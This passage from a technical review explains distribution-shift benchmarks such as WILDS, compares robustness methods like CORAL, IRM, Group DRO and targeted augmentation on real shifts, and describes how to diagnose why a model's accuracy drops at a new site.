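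WILDS poses two types of problem. In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from training, as with a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test group appears in training, but some groups are rare, and the score is the model's performance on the group it serves worst. Both fit one description. If *P*(*d*) is the distribution of data in domain *d*, then

training data = sum over all domains of *q*(*d*) × *P*(*d*),

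where *q*(*d*) is the share of the training data from that domain. The test data are another mixture, with different shares. For a new hospital *q*(*d*) is zero in training, while for a rare group it is small but above zero.

Scoring a model on its worst group reveals poor performance that an average can mask when that group is small. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a land-use model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If nine in ten test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the model's average accuracy would be 53%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it about the model's accuracy in Africa.

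A worst-group score needs enough examples in every group. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes that some iWildCam test locations have only a handful of photographs, so a single error can decide the worst-location accuracy. At a camera with four photographs, one mistake lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points. Macro F1, the official iWildCam score, averages over species, so it avoids this problem.

### The gaps in four datasets

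Koh and colleagues reported these results for standard training:

| Dataset | What is new in the test | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Train-to-train |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | Train-to-train |
| FMoW | Years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Mixed-to-test |
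| PovertyMap | Countries | Correlation with wealth, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed-to-test |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the train-to-train reference score is measured at the old sites and the mixed-to-test reference score at the new ones. Koh and colleagues add that the gaps are slightly too small, because they tuned every model for performance on unfamiliar domains and used the same settings when measuring in-distribution scores.

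In FMoW, all the test regions also appear in training and only the years are new, so the fall of 16.3 points reflects a change in time rather than a move to a new region. The reference model, which had trained on some images from the test years, was still right less than half the time in its worst region, so adding newer images alone would leave many of the errors there.

PovertyMap tests models on countries that are not in their training data. The share of variation in wealth that the predictions account for (the squared correlation) falls from about 36% in countries seen in training to 20% in new ones. Both figures are for whichever group, urban or rural, has the lower correlation.

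### Later collections

WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets and left the labelled data and scoring unchanged, so older results remain comparable. Deployers often have only unlabelled data from a new site. The additions to Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap include unlabelled images from the test domains, while iWildCam gained only a separate pool of photographs. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the accompanying paper, reports that many methods using the extra data did no better than standard training on the labelled data alone. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW.

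Wild-Time, which Yao, Choi and colleagues released in 2022, focuses on shifts that occur over time. Its datasets include yearbook portraits, hospital records and news headlines. Models trained on the earlier years performed substantially worse on the later ones, and existing methods for handling shift did little to prevent this.

Two collections from 2023 cover tabular data, such as health surveys and census records. In TableShift, Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt found that models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, and that performance dropped more where the frequency of the outcome had changed more. Liu, Wang and colleagues built WhyShift to identify which kind of change causes the drop. In their datasets it was most often a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, whereas research on images has concentrated on changes in the inputs themselves.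 A changed relationship between inputs and outcome is hard to correct without new labels.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) introduces MMDG-Bench, for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It compares nine methods on six datasets with the same networks, splits and selection rules, and tests them when one kind of input is missing or corrupted. In the fields covered here, the closest successors to WILDS are PathoROB for pathology, the BRIGHT Challenge for disaster damage and StreamTrap for camera traps. Someone deploying a model in one of those fields will usually learn more from these specialised benchmarks than from a general collection.

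### The leaderboards

WILDS has public leaderboards where developers submit results. In 2021, its creators wrote in a post for the Stanford AI Lab that a method called Fish led on several datasets. Fish is designed to make the training updates from different domains point in similar directions.

Later contenders mostly start from large pretrained models. *AutoFT* (2024) claims the best results on iWildCam and FMoW for a method that learns its own training objective. The method used a large version of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images from the web, and beat the previous best macro F1 on unseen cameras by 6.0% and the previous best worst-region accuracy on FMoW by 1.5%. For Camelyon17, *ExPLoRA* (2024) lists two leaderboard entries that use unlabelled data, CLater at 93.9% and ICON at 90.1%. These claims date from 2024, so a developer would need to check the leaderboard for the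 current leader.

Most of the fall from 93.2% to 70.3% on Camelyon17 probably came from the shift, not from harder slides at the test hospital. A later model reached 93.9% on those slides, so they can't be very hard in themselves.

Leaderboard rank is weaker evidence about training methods. Koh and colleagues used networks of modest size, so an entry may rank higher because it used a larger network or more pretraining data. A new method may also beat the published baseline just because it was tuned more carefully. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that minor changes to the training settings raised the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin, and that validation scores were only weakly correlated with test scores on iWildCam.

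Leaderboard rules can only partly limit this. The *Submission guidelines* for MillionTrees, a benchmark on finding trees in aerial images, require results from at least three random seeds and forbid using the test set for training or selection. But the organisers receive a file of predictions, and they cannot tell from it how many versions the developers tried.

### Why WILDS cannot give a failure rate

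Koh and colleagues state that they chose the ten WILDS datasets because each shows a drop in performance. An appendix describes real shifts that did not qualify, including recognising objects from cars in different places, predicting where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types, and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews by different users or from different years. Koh and colleagues also left out the New York police data.

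WILDS includes Amazon product reviews split by user. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile was only 53.8%. When Koh and colleagues split reviews from the same source by product category or by year, they found no drop in accuracy large enough to justify including those splits. Whether sentiment models fail under shift therefore depends on what changes.

The ratio of datasets on which models failed to those on which they held up can't be used as a failure rate, because the WILDS team was looking for failures and had no reason to collect successes systematically. The third criterion also excludes shifts that no method could be expected to handle. The typical WILDS gap is therefore not a reliable estimate of the typical loss in practice. It is probably too high, because the first criterion removes every small loss.

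Some datasets also cover very few sites. Camelyon17 has 455,954 image patches but only five hospitals, and the final score comes from one of them. More patches make the estimate for that hospital more precise but don't measure how well a model would perform at a sixth hospital. Results vary so much between training runs that WILDS's *Get started* page advises against developing methods on Camelyon17 alone.

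### Pretrained models and familiar test images

Koh and colleagues made the WILDS images and labels public. A large model released since then may have been trained on some of them, or on other images from the same hospitals and cameras. If so, the test no longer measures its performance on an unfamiliar domain.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, describe two ways information about the test data can leak into a model. One is pretraining on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, which may already cover the supposedly new test domain. The other is choosing among versions of a model by their test scores. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and that CLIP does very well on these benchmarks without further training, possibly because it was already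 trained on their data.

That evidence concerns older benchmarks, and WILDS looks different. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP scored consistently low on both iWildCam and FMoW before fine-tuning, and much higher after it. If CLIP had memorised the answers, its first scores should have been high. This is only modest reassurance, because a model can become familiar with a camera's background without seeing the labels, and that familiarity would show up only after fine-tuning. The finding also doesn't cover newer models with larger training sets.

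The risk that test data were also used in pretraining is probably greater in pathology, where foundation models need many slides and few are public. Zhang, Kang and colleagues found shared patients in pathology benchmarks, which shows how easily such overlap occurs. If a supplier will not disclose its pretraining data, the safest test uses images produced after the model's release.

### Shortcuts and accuracy on the line

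Suppose that one camera-trap model looks only at the animal, while another also uses the background. Their accuracies might be as follows:

| | Familiar cameras | New cameras, misleading background | New cameras, background still useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Animal and background | 90% | 60% | 85% |

A benchmark built from the second kind of new camera would rank the shortcut model first. That ranking would be correct for those cameras, but it would not reveal the risk of failure at cameras of the first kind.

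Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. Standard training does nothing to discourage shortcuts, yet it often gets the best out-of-distribution accuracy. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If shortcuts reduced accuracy in the test domains, models that gained in-distribution accuracy from them would lose accuracy out of distribution, and the pattern should weaken or reverse. Most of the leading benchmarks show the pattern strongly, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging methods that remove shortcuts.

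*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, in a suitable test, the misleading cue must reverse at the new site or at least become much less informative there. FMoW does not seem to meet this condition. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that FMoW's test images come from later years and do not reverse the false associations in the training images.

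One answer to this criticism is that Koh and colleagues designed WILDS to represent shifts that occur in practice, where not every false cue reverses. They also warn that robustness to an artificial shift need not carry over to a real one, citing a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Gains on a benchmark designed to defeat shortcuts could likewise fail to carry over to real shifts. A hospital also cares about accuracy on its own patients, however the model achieves it.

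This supports using WILDS as a sample of realistic shifts, but not as a test for shortcuts. A model that relies on recognising chest tubes can do well at ten hospitals and then fail in an emergency department. If a method for removing shortcuts does no better than standard training on WILDS, that is weak evidence that the method doesn't work, because doing well on WILDS may not require removing them.

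An average score may also hide the cases in dispute. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test images on which better in-distribution accuracy went with *worse* out-of-distribution accuracy. They found such groups, sometimes making up over half of the test set. Sara Beery, one of the creators of WILDS, is a co-author. A search for exceptions will always find some, so it matters that the groups were this large and that the images in them had something recognisable in common. If this result holds up, existing benchmarks contain evidence about shortcuts that a single overall score hides.

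### Reading a supplier's benchmark score

If a training method beats well-tuned standard training on several WILDS datasets, with several runs on each, a developer has good reason to try it. The case is stronger when one of those datasets involves the shift the developer faces, such as new cameras for a wildlife team. A high score for a finished model shows that it performed well at that benchmark's test sites, which is more informative than a score on a random split.

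A high benchmark score does not show that a model is ready for a particular hospital. A supplier might advertise 93% accuracy on Camelyon17, but half of the patches in that test contain tumour. In a laboratory where tumour is rare, a much larger share of the model's alerts would be false. The patches are also small squares cut from slides, so the benchmark does not test whether the model classifies a whole slide or a patient correctly.

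None of the official WILDS scores measures calibration either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* that a change in training cut one measure of calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17. Developers can therefore improve calibration under shift, but buyers can't tell from a leaderboard of WILDS scores whether they have.

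Before giving the 93% any weight, the laboratory should ask whether it comes from one run or an average, and whether the supplier used test scores to choose the model. It should also ask whether the supplier adapted the model using unlabelled slides from the test hospital. If so, the score is relevant only to a laboratory that can provide its own slides for the same adaptation before using the model.

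## Choosing a training method: synthetic shifts against real ones

Developers who can still retrain a model have dozens of methods to choose from. Most have published evidence of a gain under some kind of shift, often a synthetic one such as recoloured digits or photographs with added noise. On real shifts between hospitals, cameras or years, few methods have reliably beaten carefully tuned standard training. The main exceptions are pretraining on relevant images and altering the training images to mimic the differences between sites.

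### What each method minimises

During training, a network describes each image with a list of numbers, called features, and a final classifier turns these into a prediction. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Four widely tested methods differ in what they do with the losses from different domains:

| Method | What training minimises |
| --- | --- |
| Standard training | Average loss over all examples |
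| CORAL (correlation alignment) | Average loss + λ × differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features |
| IRM (invariant risk minimisation) | Average loss + λ × a penalty for features whose best classifier differs between domains |
| Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) | Average loss in whichever domain has the highest |

The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty.

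Suppose hospital A supplies 90% of the training images and hospital B supplies 10%. One model has an average loss of 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B, and another has 0.3 at A and 0.4 at B. Standard training would select the first model because its overall average loss is lower (0.26 compared with 0.31). Group DRO would select the second because its loss at its worst hospital is lower (0.4 compared with 0.8).

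IRM is meant to discourage shortcuts. If white patches in the lungs indicate pneumonia equally strongly at two hospitals, one classifier can use them at both. But if a marker in the corner of the X-ray is a strong clue at one hospital and a weak one at the other, the best classifier would weight it differently at each, so the penalty pushes the network to leave the marker out of its features.

CORAL makes the features from different sites statistically alike, which should remove traces of the scanner or camera. Like batch correction, it can also remove real signs of disease. Zhu and colleagues warn of this risk where disease prevalence varies between patient groups.

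### Results on WILDS

Koh and colleagues ran all four methods on most of the WILDS datasets. The table gives scores on the shifted test data for six of them, with the standard deviation between repeated runs:

| Dataset and score | Standard training | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
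| RxRx1, accuracy (%) | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (%) | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |

Standard training had the highest average on eight of the ten datasets, but some of its leads are too small to be meaningful. On Camelyon17, its 2-point lead over Group DRO is well within the variation between runs. Its lead of nearly 11 points over CORAL is probably real, because it is more than three times its standard error, assuming CORAL also had ten runs.

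One exception is iWildCam, where CORAL gained 1.8 points, about a ninth of the 16-point gap between familiar and new cameras. A gain that small is hard to confirm with a few runs.

The other exception is CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the score is accuracy for the worst-served demographic group. Standard training gave 92% average accuracy over all comments but only 56% for the worst-served group, which Group DRO raised to 70%. Group DRO was designed for this problem, a subpopulation shift in which the worst-served group is rare. CORAL and IRM also did well, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their software, which sampled the rare group more often during training. Resampling alone may therefore give about 10 of Group DRO's 14 points.

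Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL was also designed for a different problem, in which the developer already has unlabelled data from the new site. Their results are a good reason not to expect much from these methods at an unseen site, but weaker evidence about other uses.

### Standard training, properly tuned

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared eight training methods, including these three, with standard training and found that none clearly beat it. They used seven image datasets, one drawn from the American camera traps that Beery, Van Horn and Perona had studied. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and each held-out domain, then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

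Standard training also beat the best previously published averages on four of the datasets. On PACS, whose domains include photographs and cartoons, its accuracy was 85.7%, compared with the earlier record of 84.5%. Some of that lead probably came from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz using a larger network than most earlier work on PACS. Their own comparison doesn't have this problem, because every method used the same network on a given dataset. A developer with an old or small network should probably replace it before trying a new training objective.

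Settings such as λ are hard to choose without data from the new site. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. One option is to train with each site held out in turn, pick the settings with the best average score at the held-out sites, and retrain on all the sites. With five hospitals and 20 candidate settings, this takes 100 training runs before the final one.

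### Robustness to altered photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to real ones. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered the test photographs, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial fog. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

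A more accurate model usually does better on new photographs too, so a rise in accuracy there need not mean that a method has made the model more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measured

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the model's score on the standard test.

The expected accuracy comes from 78 models trained without any special method. Suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test average 68% on the new photographs, and those with 85% average 74%. If a method raises a model from 80% to 85% on the standard test and from 68% to 75% on the new photographs, we would expect 6 of the 7 points gained on the photographs from any model that improved as much on the standard test. The remaining point is the method's effective robustness.

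Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations chosen to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Most methods that helped with altered photographs gave little or no benefit on unaltered ones.

Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on about 300 times as many images as usual, had no effective robustness.

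A training method can reduce the drop in accuracy under a shift and still leave a model less accurate on the shifted data. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of stability across video frames, but their accuracy on that test was 8.5 points lower than without this training. A hospital needs high accuracy on its own patients, which a small drop does not guarantee.

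Taori and colleagues studied everyday photographs, so their figures may not apply to medical scans. But DISCERN, a medical method that Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, also gained far more in simulation than on real records. It is designed for clinics that enrol different kinds of patients. If the Alzheimer's patients at one clinic are older than the people they are compared with, a model can mistake signs of age for signs of disease. DISCERN estimates how much of the apparent evidence for disease comes from enrolment and removes that part. When a simulation reversed the enrolment pattern, DISCERN raised the AUC for recognising the disease from 0.043 to 0.883 in one setting and from 0.265 to 0.825 in another.

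On real records, the team trained models to predict deaths in one intensive-care database and tested them on another, then swapped the databases. DISCERN's AUC was higher than standard training's by 0.036 in one case and 0.035 in the other. Gains of that size could still be useful, though the team calls these experiments exploratory. The simulation was a far easier test because it supplied the underlying variables, which the method has to estimate when it uses real records.

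### Why gains fail to carry over

The simplest reason that training on synthetic shifts can fail to help at a new site is that the synthetic change differs from the real one. For example, training on noisy images teaches a network to ignore noise, but it doesn't help the network handle slides from a laboratory where the tissue is stained a different shade of pink.

A second reason is that developers usually have few training sites. Suppose a model learns to estimate disease severity using slides from only two hospitals. Every slide from hospital A shows severe disease (1) and has a dark stain, and every slide from hospital B shows mild disease (0) and has a light stain. Slides from the new hospital show mild disease but have dark stains.

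| | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True severity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from the tissue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate from the stain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two estimates | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three rules are perfect at both training hospitals, so standard training does not favour the right one. Group DRO does not either, because the loss at the worst hospital is zero for all of them. IRM imposes no penalty, since each rule is the best possible at both hospitals. CORAL would penalise the tissue features as well as the stain, because both differ between the hospitals. Another million slides from A and B would not help, but varying the stain artificially would, and adding a third hospital might.

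Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) analysed a more general version of this problem in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* and proved that, for a simple linear model, standard training generalises poorly when there are fewer training sites than features that vary between sites. Hospitals can differ in dozens of ways, and Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals. At two of them, most patients had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer, so a network could easily learn to treat the colours of the third hospital's slides as signs of advanced disease.

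### Blur that carried over

Training on synthetic shifts does sometimes help with real ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tests whether artificial corruptions are a fair substitute for real ones, using 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every change that helped with the artificial corruptions, including larger networks, pretraining and more varied augmentation, also helped with the real blur. Koh and colleagues also cite this line of work as evidence that training on artificially blurred images improves accuracy on images with real blur.

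Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave the lowest error on the blurry photographs. DeepAugment passes a photograph through a network that outputs images and disturbs the network's internal signals, which distorts the picture but leaves the object recognisable. Taori and colleagues found that the combination also helped on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where its effective robustness was 11.2 points.

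The two sets of results are compatible. Artificial blur resembles real blur, so training on artificial blur prepares a network for the real kind. Taori and colleagues averaged over many corruptions and compared the result with shifts that had no single obvious cause. They found that robustness to blur or changed brightness was more closely related to robustness on new photographs than robustness to most other corruptions was, but training on blurred or brightened images brought no substantial benefit on those photographs. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, varied augmentation helped with blur and artistic renditions but not with two other shifts, one of which involved clothing photographs that differed in properties such as scale.

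### Altering only what differs between sites

If augmentation works when it imitates the real shift, a developer should choose it to match the differences between sites. Gao and colleagues call this targeted augmentation. They sort the contents of an image by whether they vary between sites and whether they help with predictions at new ones. For a camera trap:

| | Useful at new sites | Not useful at new sites |
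| --- | --- | --- |
| Varies between sites | Type of habitat | Exact arrangement of trees |
| Does not vary between sites | The animal | The direction it faces |

Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping a photo, changes only the direction the animal faces, so a model can still use the arrangement of the trees as a shortcut. Methods that try to remove every difference between sites also remove information about habitat, which helps identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. Elephants, for example, are unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. A targeted augmentation changes the arrangement of the trees but keeps the animal and the habitat.

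Gao and colleagues did this by cutting animals out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from training cameras that had photographed the same species. For tumour slides, they randomly varied the two dyes. For bird recordings, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the signal to imitate different microphone settings. Their macro F1 on the iWildCam photographs was 36.5, compared with 33.3 for the best competing result. Accuracy on the Camelyon17 slides was 90.5%, compared with 75.3%, and the score on the bird recordings was 37.8%, compared with 31.8%.

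The 15-point gain on Camelyon17 is strong evidence that stain colour causes much of the loss on that benchmark. The gain on iWildCam was much smaller, which fits the earlier finding that cropping out the background closed only about half the gap between familiar and new cameras.

*D-GAP* (2025) objects that targeted augmentation is hard to apply to a new dataset because it needs expert knowledge and sometimes an outline of every animal. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants one method for all datasets, but it matters less to a pathology laboratory or a wildlife team, which usually has the expertise and needs to solve only one problem. A greater concern for ecologists is that pasting animals only into their usual habitat teaches the network to associate them with it. That might make the network worse at recognising a species that has just spread to a new area, and ecologists often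 want those records most.

### Thirty methods on pathology slides

*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 methods for telling dividing cells from lookalikes. The study held out each of five human and canine tumour types in turn and trained each method nine times per tumour type, for a total of 1,260 runs. Stain augmentation had the highest F1, at 76.0, compared with 74.7 for standard training. That lead is narrow and comes from a single dataset, and the runner-up was only 0.3 points behind.

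A larger comparison by some of the same researchers gives a better idea of how far the result holds. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, tested 30 methods on three tasks in 7,560 runs. Besides the dividing cells, they used Camelyon17 and HISTOPANTUM, a new dataset for finding tumours in one type of cancer after training on three others. The F1 scores for seven of the methods were:

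| | Camelyon17 | Dividing cells | HISTOPANTUM | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on pathology images | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Stain normalisation (Macenko) | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| Standard training | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Group DRO | 94.4 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 |
| IRM | 94.7 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

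Pretraining ranked first because of HISTOPANTUM, whose slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the same archive that supplied 19 million patches for pretraining the network. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, even though none of the patches were the same. Without HISTOPANTUM, the three methods are almost level, with stain augmentation averaging 86.1, pretraining 85.7 and standard training 85.1.

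Most of stain augmentation's lead over standard training also comes from HISTOPANTUM, where it depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the team used a random 3% of that dataset, standard training scored 87.3, nearly 10 points more than with all the images, and stain augmentation scored 87.4. Perhaps longer training on many similar slides gave the network more chance to learn their colours.

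Tuning affected scores more than the choice between most methods did. On the dividing cells, a method called CAD scored 50.2 in the first comparison and 73.5 in the second, and a variant of it rose from 55.7 to 74.6. Standard training scored 74.7 both times. CAD and its variant probably improved because the team had checked, before the second comparison, which settings allowed each method to train properly.

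The details of standard training matter just as much. Standard training reached 95.6% accuracy on Camelyon17 in the study by Zamanitajeddin and colleagues, but 70.3% in WILDS. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, used ordinary augmentation, trained on four hospitals at a time instead of three, and averaged the results over all five as test hospitals. Easier test hospitals can't be the main reason for the gap, because even the hardest of the five had an average F1 of about 93% across the methods. The two studies do not show which of the other differences was responsible, but the gap is a good reason to improve the standard training setup before changing the objective.

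### Pretraining at scale

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found small gains from extra data, but those data were general photographs. Models pretrained on images from the relevant field have since done better, though not everywhere.

The evidence is strongest in pathology, especially where labels are scarce. When Zamanitajeddin and colleagues used only 1% of Camelyon17, pretraining on pathology images raised F1 from 85.8 to 93.2, but it made almost no difference with the full dataset. It also did not help on a reduced dataset of dividing cells, where F1 was 71.1 with pathology pretraining and 72.6 without. In a 2026 sarcoma study, Chai and colleagues found that pathology foundation models did better on slides from other laboratories, but these models had other advantages, such as newer designs, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

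Pretraining helps camera-trap models unless later training undoes the benefit, as ordinary fine-tuning did with BioCLIP 2 in the 2026 StreamTrap study.

The evidence that pretraining protects a model from shift is weakest for satellite images. Neither the tests by Lehmann and colleagues nor the BRIGHT Challenge, both from 2026, gave clear support for it.

Pretraining on more images therefore does not guarantee a robust model. Robustness seems to depend on how closely those images resemble the ones the model is used on, and on how the developer adapts the network after pretraining.

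### An order in which to try them

A developer preparing a model for new sites could try the methods in this order, starting with those that cost little and have the best record on real shifts:

1. **Tune standard training well.** Use a modern network, ordinary augmentation and whole sites held out for choosing settings. This may be enough, and it provides the score that every other method has to beat.
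2. **Compare a few pretrained networks from the field.** Train only a small classifier or a few added weights on top of each, and include one network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Check that the pretraining data did not include the test sites.
3. **Augment whatever visibly differs between sites.** For H&E slides this means the stain, and for camera traps the background. It adds little to the cost of training, although cutting out animals takes extra work.
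4. **Add training sites.** A modest number of images from each of several new hospitals will probably help more than many from one already in the data, because each new site can rule out some shortcuts. If the destination is known, labelled images from there are better still.
5. **If a known group is rare in training and does badly, show it to the network more often.** Group DRO is worth trying if resampling is not enough.
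6. **Leave CORAL and IRM until last.** CORAL has at least one small success on unseen cameras. IRM did worse than standard training on every WILDS dataset where Koh and colleagues tried it except CivilComments, where resampling explains the gain.

At each step, the developer should compare methods by their average scores at held-out sites over several runs. If scores vary as much between runs as they did for standard training on Camelyon17 in WILDS, reliably detecting a difference of about 6 points takes ten runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 80. It might be better to use that computing time to try another method, or the money to label more data.

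## Finding the cause of a performance drop

Retraining is not always the right fix for a model that does worse at a new site. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. Their tests pointed to one variable, the number of emergency visits, which the team found the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After they corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant drop in any sizeable group. Retraining might have hidden the extraction error.

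To choose a repair, a developer needs to know how much of the drop each change caused. The two methods described next estimate this, and each needs labelled cases from both sites.

### Comparing similar cases

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two sites on the kinds of case that are common at both. Take again the X-ray model whose accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, so that its error rate rose from 10% to 28%. Suppose that there are only two types of image, those of patients standing up and those taken at the bedside:

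| | Share at old hospital | Share at new hospital | Error at old hospital | Error at new hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | 80% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Bedside | 20% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of images from each hospital and train a classifier to predict which hospital an image came from. In this pool, a third of the standing images and three-quarters of the bedside images come from the new hospital.
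2. Weight each old image by the probability that it came from the new hospital, and each new image by the probability that it came from the old one. Both weighted sets then contain 64% standing and 36% bedside images.
3. Calculate the error rate in each weighted set. It is 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 30 = 14% for the old hospital and 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 40 = 20.8% for the new one.
4. Subtract each error rate from the next, going from 10% to 14%, 20.8% and 28%.

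The 18 points then divide into

harder cases that were already familiar = 14 − 10 = 4 points,

changed relation between image and answer = 20.8 − 14 = 6.8 points,

cases that were less common in training = 28 − 20.8 = 7.2 points.

Cai and colleagues suggest giving familiar but harder cases more weight in training and collecting more examples of uncommon ones. A changed relation may require new labels from the new site, or an extra variable that explains the difference. They warn that the division between familiar and uncommon cases is partly arbitrary, so it is safer to attribute their combined 11.2 points to changed inputs.

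The same arithmetic can measure the effect of a change in class frequencies. If the rows of the table were healthy and sick patients instead of standing and bedside images, the 11.2 points would come from the change in disease frequency and the 6.8 points from changes within each class. It makes sense to run this version first, because the version based on image type would count part of a change in disease frequency as a changed relation.

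Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method correctly attributed most of the drop, 6.3 points (standard error about 1), to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed that drop to a change in the inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

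### When the sites have too little in common

The weights are useful only if the two sites have enough similar cases. If the classifier can almost always tell where an image came from, most images get a weight near zero and the result depends on a few unusual ones. The network that could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones almost perfectly would be of little use for computing these weights.

A simple warning sign is the effective number of cases,

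(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 images have a weight of 0.01 and the other ten have a weight of 0.5. The effective number of images is about 85, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from 85 equally weighted images. The developer should calculate this number for both sites.

If the sites overlap too little, the developer can compare them on fewer features, such as age, ward and type of examination. But any difference those features leave out may then appear as a changed relation. The method also applies directly only to measures that average a loss over individual cases, such as accuracy, and not to F1 or AUC.

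The cause assigned to a performance drop can depend on the features used in the analysis. Cai and colleagues compared standard training with DANN, which trains a network to produce features that look alike at the old and new sites, on the same FMoW satellite images and labels. Using each network's own features, they attributed nearly all of the 7.4-point drop under standard training to changed inputs. DANN's drop was almost as large, at 7.0 points, but they attributed 5.3 of those points to a changed relation between the features and the label. DANN had made the features more alike across sites, but similar features no longer implied the same type of land use.

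### Sharing the drop with Shapley values

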